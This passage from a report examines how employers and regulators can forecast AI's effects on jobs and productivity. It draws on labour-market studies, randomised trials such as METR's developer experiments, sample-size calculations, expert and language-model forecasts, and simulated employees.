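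Frank and colleagues take this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they say their study can't establish cause. There are other reasons for doubt. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the score for language models could not have been detecting their effects. In the combined model, higher exposure to language models went with slightly lower unemployment. And with a dozen scores and only about two dozen occupation groups, a statistical model can pick up long-standing differences between groups, such as builders and teachers, that have nothing to do with AI.

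Employment since ChatGPT is a more relevant test, but one research project's findings on it have already changed. In July 2025 Dominski and Lee reported that employment had fallen more in occupations with higher exposure. According to Lund and colleagues, each extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The project's new results, published in November 2026 in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* by Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), use rebuilt exposure scores and data up to June 2026. They show no loss of total employment in occupations whose exposure had risen more since the arrival of chatbots.

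The new version does find a change in who has the jobs. For each increase of about 12 points in an occupation's exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, mostly in office and customer service work and among people without a degree. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers were probably hiring fewer of them rather than laying them off. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

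Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. They found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022, which supports an AI explanation, but the effect shrank by up to half when they accounted for how common remote work was in each occupation. Other economists dispute how much of the decline is due to AI. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report that the rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for highly exposed US workers than for others.

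These employment and unemployment results are correlations across occupations, so they don't show what will happen at one firm. Every employer of support staff would get the same exposure score, yet the customer-service leaders in Gartner's survey had handled staffing very differently. Yu (2026) likewise argues in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* that an occupation's average working conditions can't describe every workplace. An employer could make a closer estimate by scoring the tasks its own staff do. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (2025) uses this approach with a national survey in which workers report their own tasks, so two people with the same job title can have different scores.

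### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Danish data allow comparisons between workplaces instead of occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations that the 2023 ratings classified as exposed, including customer support, software development and teaching. They compared how pay and hours changed after the launch of ChatGPT for workers who used chatbots and workers who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences.

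Two years after the launch, they found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The same was true of total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Yet where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% used one daily. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output.

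Denmark has also seen a decline in young workers in several exposed occupations, but their share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the fall of about 0.6 points.

This is the most useful of the labour-market studies for judging exposure scores, because it separates what AI could do from whether a workplace uses it. But the comparison would miss any effect that reached both groups, such as hiring freezes at firms that expected AI to do the work later. The result is also an average, so some of the 7,000 workplaces may have cut jobs while others added them. The tools were chatbots, which leave a worker in charge of each step. An agent that closes support cases on its own could have a larger effect.

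### From tasks to jobs

Even a correct list of the tasks that AI will speed up isn't enough to predict how many people a firm will need. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that this number depends on how much of the work AI automates, how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and whether new tasks appear. A simple formula covers the first two factors.

Suppose that output per worker rises by a factor of 1 + *g*. If wages are the firm's only cost and stay the same, each unit of output now costs 1/(1 + *g*) as much as before. If the firm passes all of this saving on to its customers, the price falls by the same factor. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, describes how strongly sales respond: they grow by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*e*. The number of workers needed is sales divided by output per worker, so employment changes by the factor

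(1 + *g*)^*e* / (1 + *g*) = (1 + *g*)^(*e* − 1)

Suppose a firm with 200 staff runs support desks for other companies. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill 40% of the day, a day's work takes 0.8 days, so output per worker rises by 25% (*g* = 0.25). The price falls by 20%.

| Elasticity *e* | Change in chats sold | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 160 | −20% |
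| 0.5 | +12% | 179 | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 200 | none |
| 2 | +56% | 250 | +25% |

The same AI, with the same effect on every task, leads to 21 fewer jobs or 50 more, depending on the customers. Exposure scores contain no information about *e*.

The assumptions matter as much as the elasticity. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, its price and sales stay the same, and it needs 20% fewer workers whatever the value of *e*. Most firms also have costs other than wages. If wages are 40% of costs, the saving cuts the price by only 8%. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 18% and the firm needs 5% fewer workers, rather than the 25% more that the simple formula predicts. For small changes, jobs grow only if *e* is greater than 1 divided by wages' share of costs, which is 2.5 here.

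The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. But the AI costs money, quality may rise or fall, and staff may take on new work, as many did in Denmark. Demand also depends on competitors' prices. A support firm that cuts its price before its rivals may win many of their clients, which amounts to a high elasticity. If the rivals cut their prices too, the firms will share only the extra business that lower prices bring to the whole industry, which may be very little.

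### What an employer would need to know

An exposure score is a poor starting point for *g* because it weights tasks by whether they are core or supplemental rather than by the hours they take. The support firm needs to know what share of their time its staff spend on each task, how often they will use the AI for it, and how much time they will save after checking its work. Trials can measure some of this. If staff used the AI on only half of the cases in the example above, *g* would be 11% instead of 25%.

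The firm can get the share of wages from its accounts. It may be able to estimate *e* from how clients responded to past price changes, though a 20% price cut may be far larger than any it has made. An in-house support desk doesn't charge for chats, so the formula doesn't directly apply. The number of chats depends on how much the company sells, how often its products go wrong and perhaps how quickly customers get an answer.

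Suppose the firm narrows *g* to between 10% and 25%, and *e* to between 0.5 and 1.5. Under the simple formula, its forecast runs from 11% fewer jobs to 12% more, so the firm still can't tell whether the desk will grow or shrink.

An employer has an advantage over an economist because it makes the staffing decision itself. It could write in its assessment that it will make no support worker redundant in the first year and will fill at least half of any vacancies. An auditor could check both against the payroll without knowing *g* or *e*. These are commitments rather than forecasts, and whether the firm could afford to keep them would still depend on its customers.

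## Forecasting from trials and pilots

An employer can estimate how much faster its staff will work with an AI by trying it on some of their work and measuring the result. In a randomised trial, the employer randomly assigns which tasks, workers or teams use the AI, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance. In a pilot, managers usually choose who uses the AI first and compare their results with those of colleagues or with the previous year's. Either way, the employer assumes that the effect it measured will hold for the rest of its work.

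That assumption can fail even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose the support firm's agent shortens routine chats by 20% and lengthens complaints by 10%, and that both kinds take equally long without it. The firm tests the agent on a team whose chats are 90% routine and measures a time saving of 17%. If only half the chats across the whole desk are routine, the saving across the desk will be 5%. The firm could correct for this by measuring each kind separately and weighting the results by the whole desk's mix of chats. But it would have to realise that the kind of chat matters, and the pilot team would have to handle enough complaints to give a reliable figure for them.

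### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

One trial in software development contradicted almost everyone's expectations. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

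Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They did 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

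METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, gave them a detailed description of the study, and offered most of them up to $50 for a close guess. The table gives the change in task time when AI was allowed.

| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| Developers, in advance | −24% |
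| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The economists' forecast implies that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take about 61 minutes with it, but the measured result implies 119. The developers who did the work still believed afterward that AI had saved them time. A firm that judged its pilot by asking the participants could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

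The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Their time estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. Tasks in the AI group took 34% longer in the raw data, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts gives the 19% figure.

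Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have overused it, they knew their code too well to need much help, the projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors share. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The study had only 16 developers, so the evidence for any single explanation is suggestive at best.

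Earlier trials had instead found gains from using AI. In one, developers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster, and another found a 21% gain on a more realistic but still artificial task. All these results could be accurate for the trials' own participants. But an employer that used the web server result to forecast the effect on experienced staff working on old, complicated code would probably have been badly wrong.

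One trial cannot show how much the effect varies between settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to estimate this from the typical variation between trials in other fields. With figures from economics, a repeat of the METR trial elsewhere could find anything from work going 2.4 times faster to work taking 2.8 times as long, even with the same AI tools. Most of the width of that range comes from the borrowed figures, and a firm whose other sites closely resemble the tested one could reasonably expect less variation. But the METR trial's own interval of +2% to +39% accounts only for chance within that trial, so it is too narrow to forecast the effect at a different company.

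### Losing the group without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a wider range of projects. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 METR had decided to change the method, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

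METR considers these figures only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, because a growing share of developers would not do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

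Suppose, for illustration, that developers held back one task in three, and that AI would have halved the time those tasks took. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving would be 19% rather than the measured 4%. This is the selective labels problem again, because METR has no times for the tasks that developers held back.

The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% time saving overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD used these figures to make a deliberately generous allowance for the missing tasks and people, which raised the estimated saving to about 20%. As TFD says, this is a rough guess, because no one can tell from the submitted tasks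 how different the others were.

In its next experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), METR gave every participant AI, randomly assigning each either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

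Participants in this design never have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks, but the design doesn't measure how much either model improves on unaided work. That may not matter to an employer whose staff already use AI, since it is deciding whether to replace one tool with a better one. But a regulator who wants to know how AI has changed a job would need that comparison. A gain on one research task also may not carry over to others.

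The post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI, and timing people only as they do them with AI. It estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks of about an hour each. This is cheap, but it replaces the control group with a forecast, and the correlation of 0.59 in METR's first trial suggests that estimates for single tasks are rough. The errors would matter less across 50 tasks, unless the estimators all guessed too high or all guessed too low.

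Researchers can also look for the effect in a firm's own records, as METR did at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on performance data, staffing data and surveys, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An employer that submits its own pilot as evidence for an approval would have similar control over what outsiders see.

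### What firms have measured

Most trials inside firms measure individual tasks over a short period. Alibaba's trial, for example, lasted 17 days and measured individual chats. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 staff at a multinational industrial company did three office tasks with or without AI. The AI group was faster at all three. Its work was better when the task was to package existing knowledge or create something new, but worse when it was to find things out. The experiment measured speed and quality on those three tasks, so it can't show whether the company got more done.

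Some studies have followed office workers for longer, but without randomising them. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) tracked activity in Microsoft's office software at several large companies for 20 weeks after people started using AI. Among those who used it more than 100 times, actions in programs such as Word rose by 21.2% and actions in communication programs by 7.1%, relative to a comparison group. An action is something like editing a document, so a rise could mean more useful work or just more documents.

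Activity can grow much faster than results. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that the output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, research output could have grown far less than code, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

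*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the closest evidence on AI agents in whole firms. It uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars, to compare firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools made people more productive at coding, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output or their employment. With agents, work slowed down at code review, where colleagues check each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. A trial that timed only the coding would have missed this delay. However, the firms chose when to adopt, so some of the differences may have other causes.

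For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years, though 69% of the firms were using it. These answers are impressions, collected by early 2026 at the latest, and many firms had barely begun using AI.

AI sometimes has large effects on whole businesses. In 2024 a Chinese e-commerce platform built AI into the software that sellers use to run their shops. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) matched sellers who adopted it with similar sellers who didn't, all with annual sales under 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mainly through more orders, and the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains. Adoption wasn't randomly assigned, though a second statistical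 method gave a consistent result. The results probably differ from those at the software firms because a tiny shop has few colleagues who must check or pass on the work, so time saved on a task benefits the business directly.

### Why the rest of the firm may respond differently

People who join a pilot are often those who expect to gain from it. Counts's figures describe employees who chose to use AI more than 100 times, and a manager who expects everyone to gain as much is assuming that reluctant colleagues would use it as often and as well. Making use compulsory doesn't solve this. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more people tried it, but monthly counts clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

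The company later lowered the target to 100, branch by branch. Queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop came from the repeated and off-task ones. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. A pilot with volunteers could not have predicted the padding or its effect on sales, because volunteers have no quota to meet.

The choice of site can mislead in the same way. A manager who wants the pilot to succeed will pick a well-run team with tidy records and a keen supervisor. A firm with 20 teams could instead choose its pilot teams at random from all 20. This costs nothing and removes the error from selective choice, but not the error from a small sample.

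A pilot may also end before the important changes begin. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often came from reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. They were Anthropic's customers, so their accounts probably lean towards success stories. Still, a firm that gives AI to a few teams for six weeks and keeps everyone's job the same will learn little about what happens once it redesigns the jobs, and a fall in hiring takes months to show up.

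A longer pilot creates a different problem, because the tool goes out of date. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert around five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached the same success rate on tasks of about 12 hours. The second figure is very uncertain (the interval is 5.3 to 66 hours), but a firm that spends a year on a careful trial will usually be forecasting the effects of a model it no longer plans to use.

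Effects between teams are the hardest to detect. Suppose a software company has ten teams that each submit 20 code changes a week to a shared group of reviewers, who can handle 240. In the pilot, one team gets an AI agent and doubles its output. The reviewers can handle the resulting 220 changes, so the pilot looks like a complete success. When all ten teams get the agent, the reviewers receive 400 changes and the backlog grows by 160 every week.

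Randomising the teams doesn't remove this error and can hide it. If five of the ten teams get the agent, the reviewers receive 300 changes and fall behind, which delays all ten teams. Comparing the two groups cancels out any harm they share, so the agent would appear to cause no delay. Data from the analytics company Faros AI, cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026), suggest that such harm is common. Across 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. To detect shared harm in a trial, a firm has to give the agent to everyone who shares the same reviewers and compare them with a separate unit that has its own reviewers.

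### How many teams a trial needs

Randomising whole teams captures more of these effects, but a firm soon runs out of teams. Some teams always do better than others, so the group with the agent may come out ahead by luck. A standard rule gives the number of units needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16(*s*/*d*)²

*s* is the standard deviation of the outcome between units, and *d* is the smallest change the firm wants to detect. The rule follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is *s*√(2/*n*). Researchers conventionally count a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of about 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of passing that test. Setting *d* = 2.8*s*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7(*s*/*d*)², which people round up to 16.

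If teams' output varies by 20% and the firm wants to detect a 5% change, it needs 16 × 4² = 256 teams in each group, or 512 in all. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many teams.

| Change to detect | Teams per group if teams vary by 20% | Teams per group if teams vary by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 64 | 16 |
| 5% | 256 | 64 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 400 |

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. A trial would need about 3,300 teams in each group to detect an effect of that size.

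If the support firm's 200 staff are divided into teams of ten, there are 20 teams, ten in each group, and the smallest change the firm could reliably detect is about 25%. If the agent raised output by 5%, the firm would have less than one chance in ten of getting a statistically significant result, and more than one chance in four of seeing the group with the agent do worse. If the agent lowered the quality of service by 5%, the pilot would almost certainly find no significant effect on quality, and a regulator would be mistaken to take this as a sign of safety.

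The firm can learn more from its 20 teams by comparing each team with its own earlier record, which removes lasting differences between teams. If *r* is the correlation between a team's output before and during the trial, the number of teams needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* at 0.8, the number needed drops from 256 to 92, which is still far more than the firm has.

Randomising smaller units helps more. Alibaba assigned 647 individual workers, and METR got 246 observations from 16 people by randomising each task. But trials with smaller units capture fewer of the effects on the organisation. A trial that randomises single chats can show whether the agent answers faster but not whether workers lose skill, because every worker is in both groups. Measuring effects on staffing or on how the whole firm runs would require randomising firms, and an employer has only one.

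Detecting rare harms takes a large sample, whatever the unit of measurement. If an agent makes a serious mistake in a share *p* of chats, the chance that a pilot of *N* chats contains no serious mistakes is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 1,000 chats and a rate of 0.3%, this is about 5%. So a firm that saw no serious mistakes in 1,000 chats can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. At 2,000 chats a day, a rate just under that would still mean about six serious mistakes a day.

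A group of firms could detect a smaller effect than one firm could alone. If 26 firms the size of the support firm ran the same trial and pooled the results, they would have 520 teams, enough to detect a 5% change. They would have to agree in advance on the agent, the outcome and the dates, and competitors may not want to share the results. The pooled result would be the average effect across all the firms, which may differ from the effect in any one of them.

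## Asking experts, forecasters and simulated employees

A firm with 20 teams can't measure a 5% change in output, but it can ask people to predict one. Predictions cost little to collect, don't require anyone to work without AI, and can cover effects that would appear only after a pilot ends. They can also be badly wrong, as the experts' forecasts for METR's first developer trial were. To measure how often this happens, researchers have collected predictions of many experiments' results before the forecasters could see them.

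### Academic experts

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys in turn for ten minutes. They split the workers into 18 groups with different reasons to try hard, such as a small bonus or a comparison with other people's scores. They showed academics the results for three groups and asked them to predict the average scores of the other 15. The average forecasts of the 208 academics who answered in full had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and were more accurate than those of 96% of the individual academics.

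Averaging forecasts works because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each forecast equals the true effect plus a shared error *b* and a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(*b*² + σ²/*n*). The table gives this error in percentage points when σ is 10.

| Forecasts averaged | Shared error of 5 points | Shared error of 20 points |
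|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 20.0 |

Averaging five forecasts removes most of the personal error, which fits DellaVigna and Pope's finding that the average of five academics was already much better than one academic. But adding forecasters does not remove the error they share. In METR's trial, the average forecast of 34 economists was 58 percentage points too optimistic. With that many forecasters, little of the error can have been personal, so asking another hundred economists would hardly have helped.

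Choosing whom to ask is also hard. Academics with more citations, higher rank or experience of the topic were no more accurate than other academics. Accuracy on one part of the task did predict accuracy on the rest, especially among non-experts. The top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, selected this way, beat the academics by 15%.

Pressing keys is very different from office work, and DellaVigna and Pope accept that experts might do better where knowledge of institutions matters. The Social Science Prediction Platform allows a wider test. Researchers post surveys there describing studies whose results aren't out yet. A survey usually takes five to 20 minutes and typically gets about 50 responses. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from the first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite predictive of the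 actual effect, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and people who were more confident were less accurate.

The platform's organisers therefore suggest combining a small crowd's forecasts, shrinking them toward realistic benchmarks and giving more weight to people with a good forecasting record. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) varied the question format at random and found that this generally had little effect on forecasts, except that people gave higher numbers when the answer slider covered a wider range. A regulator's standard form would have to fix that range.

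Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, pooled 104 papers with more than 41,000 forecasters and checked how often the forecasts identified the better of two policies. Some ways of averaging the forecasts beat a coin toss, but the paper describes the forecasters' performance as weak to moderate in certain tasks. In one example, a field experiment with "lost" wallets, economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money in them and 66% of those containing $94. The actual figures were 39% and 66%. The economists were right about the wallets containing $94, but they missed that money raised the return rate because they overestimated how many empty wallets people would return. An assessor could make the same mistake by correctly predicting a support desk's performance with an AI agent but overestimating its performance without one.

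### Superforecasters on AI

Superforecasters are people with a record of highly accurate forecasts, such as a place in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR questioned ten superforecasters and eight specialists in forecasting AI in a pilot. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the results.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. To make this checkable, the organisers asked for the chance that "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the organisers told both groups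 to assume that AI had outperformed researchers on month-long projects, the answers were closer, at 20.5% and 18%.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The organisers asked about events that would signal an economic and social upheaval, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a tripling of AI progress, but a gap remained.

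The main question runs to the end of 2028, so a "no" can't be confirmed until then, and the conditional forecasts can be scored only if their conditions are met. Someone who gives an event a 0.5% chance puts the probability of it not happening at 99.5%, only about 1.2 times the 82% implied by an 18% forecast, so it would take many such questions to show which group to trust. Employers couldn't apply these forecasts directly to a workplace, because they concern the whole world.

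### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast hundreds of results at little cost, so researchers can score it on far more questions than a busy expert would answer. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their trials, and compared the forecasts with the published results. She measured effects in standard deviations (SD), so an effect of 0.2 SD on output means average output rises by a fifth of the usual spread between people.

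The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result, and the average error was 0.098 SD. The table compares it with older models and two crude rules on the same questions.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root), SD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.15 |
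| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.17 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.19 |
| Always "no effect" | 0.0400 | 0.20 |

The forecasts are clearly informative, but their errors are small partly because the effects are small. Always predicting "no effect" would have given a typical error only about a third larger than GPT-6 Astra's. Some of the model's error also comes from chance variation in the trials. Adjusting for this, where the papers gave enough detail, makes the model look better, with a squared error of 0.0145 against 0.0383 for "no effect".

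For a small employer, a forecast could be more accurate than a pilot. In the support firm whose teams vary by 20%, a typical forecast error of 0.15 SD would be three percentage points of output, while the firm's own pilot with 20 teams has a standard error of about nine. If Vivalt's accuracy carried over, the forecast would be three times as precise as the pilot, and even a flat guess of "no effect" would be more accurate than the pilot. But a guess near zero does well when most effects are small and badly when one is large, and the gate is meant to catch the large ones. A few papers with very poor forecasts account for much of the squared error in Vivalt's sample. Most of the trials also concern individuals such as students or job seekers, and nobody has shown that the accuracy carries over to teams.

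The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from every model except GPT-5.1 contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The ranges from the Irish drug-cost models were much less reliable. A regulator could use a wide range as a reason to require a trial.

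These scores would not measure forecasting skill if the models had already seen the results in training. Vivalt used only papers that came out after each model's stated cut-off date, gave the models no web access, and excluded a whole paper if any of its findings had appeared earlier in a talk, abstract or news story. She also asked the models to flag any result they recalled, and they flagged some in papers she had already excluded but none in the sample. Every model still beat the average-effect rule when up to half the papers were dropped, starting with the best-forecast ones. Three papers, which supplied 611 of the 862 questions, had pilot results in their plans. Without those papers, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 0.023, against 0.038 for using the average of the other papers as the forecast.

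Selection is a bigger concern. Vivalt used models to draft 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 matched a published result closely enough to use. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and their results may be the easiest to forecast. Longer plans tended to produce better forecasts, so an employer who describes a deployment in two paragraphs would probably get worse ones. The full sample of 36 papers includes a three-month trial of AI help with patent drafting, but a few workplace trials can't establish how well the method works for workplace AI.

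Older models did well on easier material. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 469 effects were as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies unpublished at the training cut-off. The working-paper version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects, an error that a correlation doesn't detect. GPT-4 was also less accurate on 15 very large studies that each tested many treatments, though pooled experts did no better.

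Training a model on past experiments can bring its simulated answers closer to people's. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small open model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

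### Simulating a firm's own staff

In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (May 2026), Vaid and Whillans propose building a simulated copy of each consenting employee from three kinds of data. Personnel records supply the person's role, team and manager. Questionnaires measure things like engagement, trust in the team and creativity. Calendars and programs such as Microsoft Teams can supply the events of each working day, or a language model can invent them.

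A language model plays each employee, guided by the person's background and questionnaire scores. To test an AI rollout, the firm specifies which simulated employees get the tool and when. The simulation runs through successive working days and predicts engagement, trust, collaboration and use of the tool. Managers can also survey or interview the simulated staff. A firm could try three rollout plans on the same simulated workforce, which is impossible with a real one. A reliable forecast of who would use the tool would be particularly valuable, since drug forecasters made their largest errors in predicting uptake.

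Vaid and Whillans write that they have developed and validated such a platform, but their article describes suitable tests without giving any results. Simulated employees should resemble real ones in their average mood and attitudes, in how much these vary from day to day, and in how they move together and change over time. The simulation should also reproduce the known effects of past policy changes. This last test matters most for an advance assessment, because a simulation could match staff perfectly on an ordinary day and still wrongly predict how they would respond to an AI agent. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title. The best test cases would be changes the firm has never written about publicly, because a model's training data may include accounts of the others.

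Simulating employees poses a high privacy risk, because the firm would hold each worker's personnel file, psychological scores and record of daily activity in a form that lets managers question a copy of the worker. Vaid and Whillans would treat a test on simulated employees as closer to an experiment on the employees themselves than to ordinary modelling. They want fresh consent whenever the purpose changes, technical barriers that keep the output out of performance reviews, a log of every query, and outside audits. Consent is a weak safeguard, however, when the employer asks for it. In the European Union, the simulation would probably need its own data protection impact assessment before the firm could use it to forecast the effects of anything else.

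Simulating only the employees who consent can also distort the forecast. Suppose 60% of staff agree to take part, and 70% of them would use the new tool, compared with 30% of those who decline. Even a simulation that copied every participant perfectly would predict 70% uptake, when the true figure would be 54%. Vaid and Whillans recognise this problem and want developers to disclose whom the simulation covers. They also suggest that large employers file "Behavioral Impact Assessments" containing the forecasts before restructuring work around AI, and share the assessments with workers' representatives.

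### Listing harms and estimating their chances

A panel or simulation covers only the questions somebody puts to it, and few people would have thought to ask about Alibaba's frustrated customers. An August 2026 study by La Malfa and colleagues can help with finding such questions. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O*NET and had GPT-4o mini write up to five ways an agent could cause harm in each. This produced 8,356 scenarios, labelled by severity and by whether the agent assists or replaces a worker. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios for their own job, and the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5.

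A plausible harm is not necessarily a likely one. A list of harms is good if it includes whatever goes wrong, but estimates of their likelihood need to be well calibrated. Suppose the support firm lists 40 plausible harms, and only four harms occur within a year, all of them on the list. The list was excellent, but a regulator who treated every item as likely would have been wrong about 36 of them.

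La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating the scenario counts in their list as frequencies. The list has 1,782 scenarios involving erosion of skills and oversight and 82 involving job loss, but this doesn't make the first 22 times as likely. GPT-4o mini worked through one task at a time, but a job usually disappears because many of its tasks change together.

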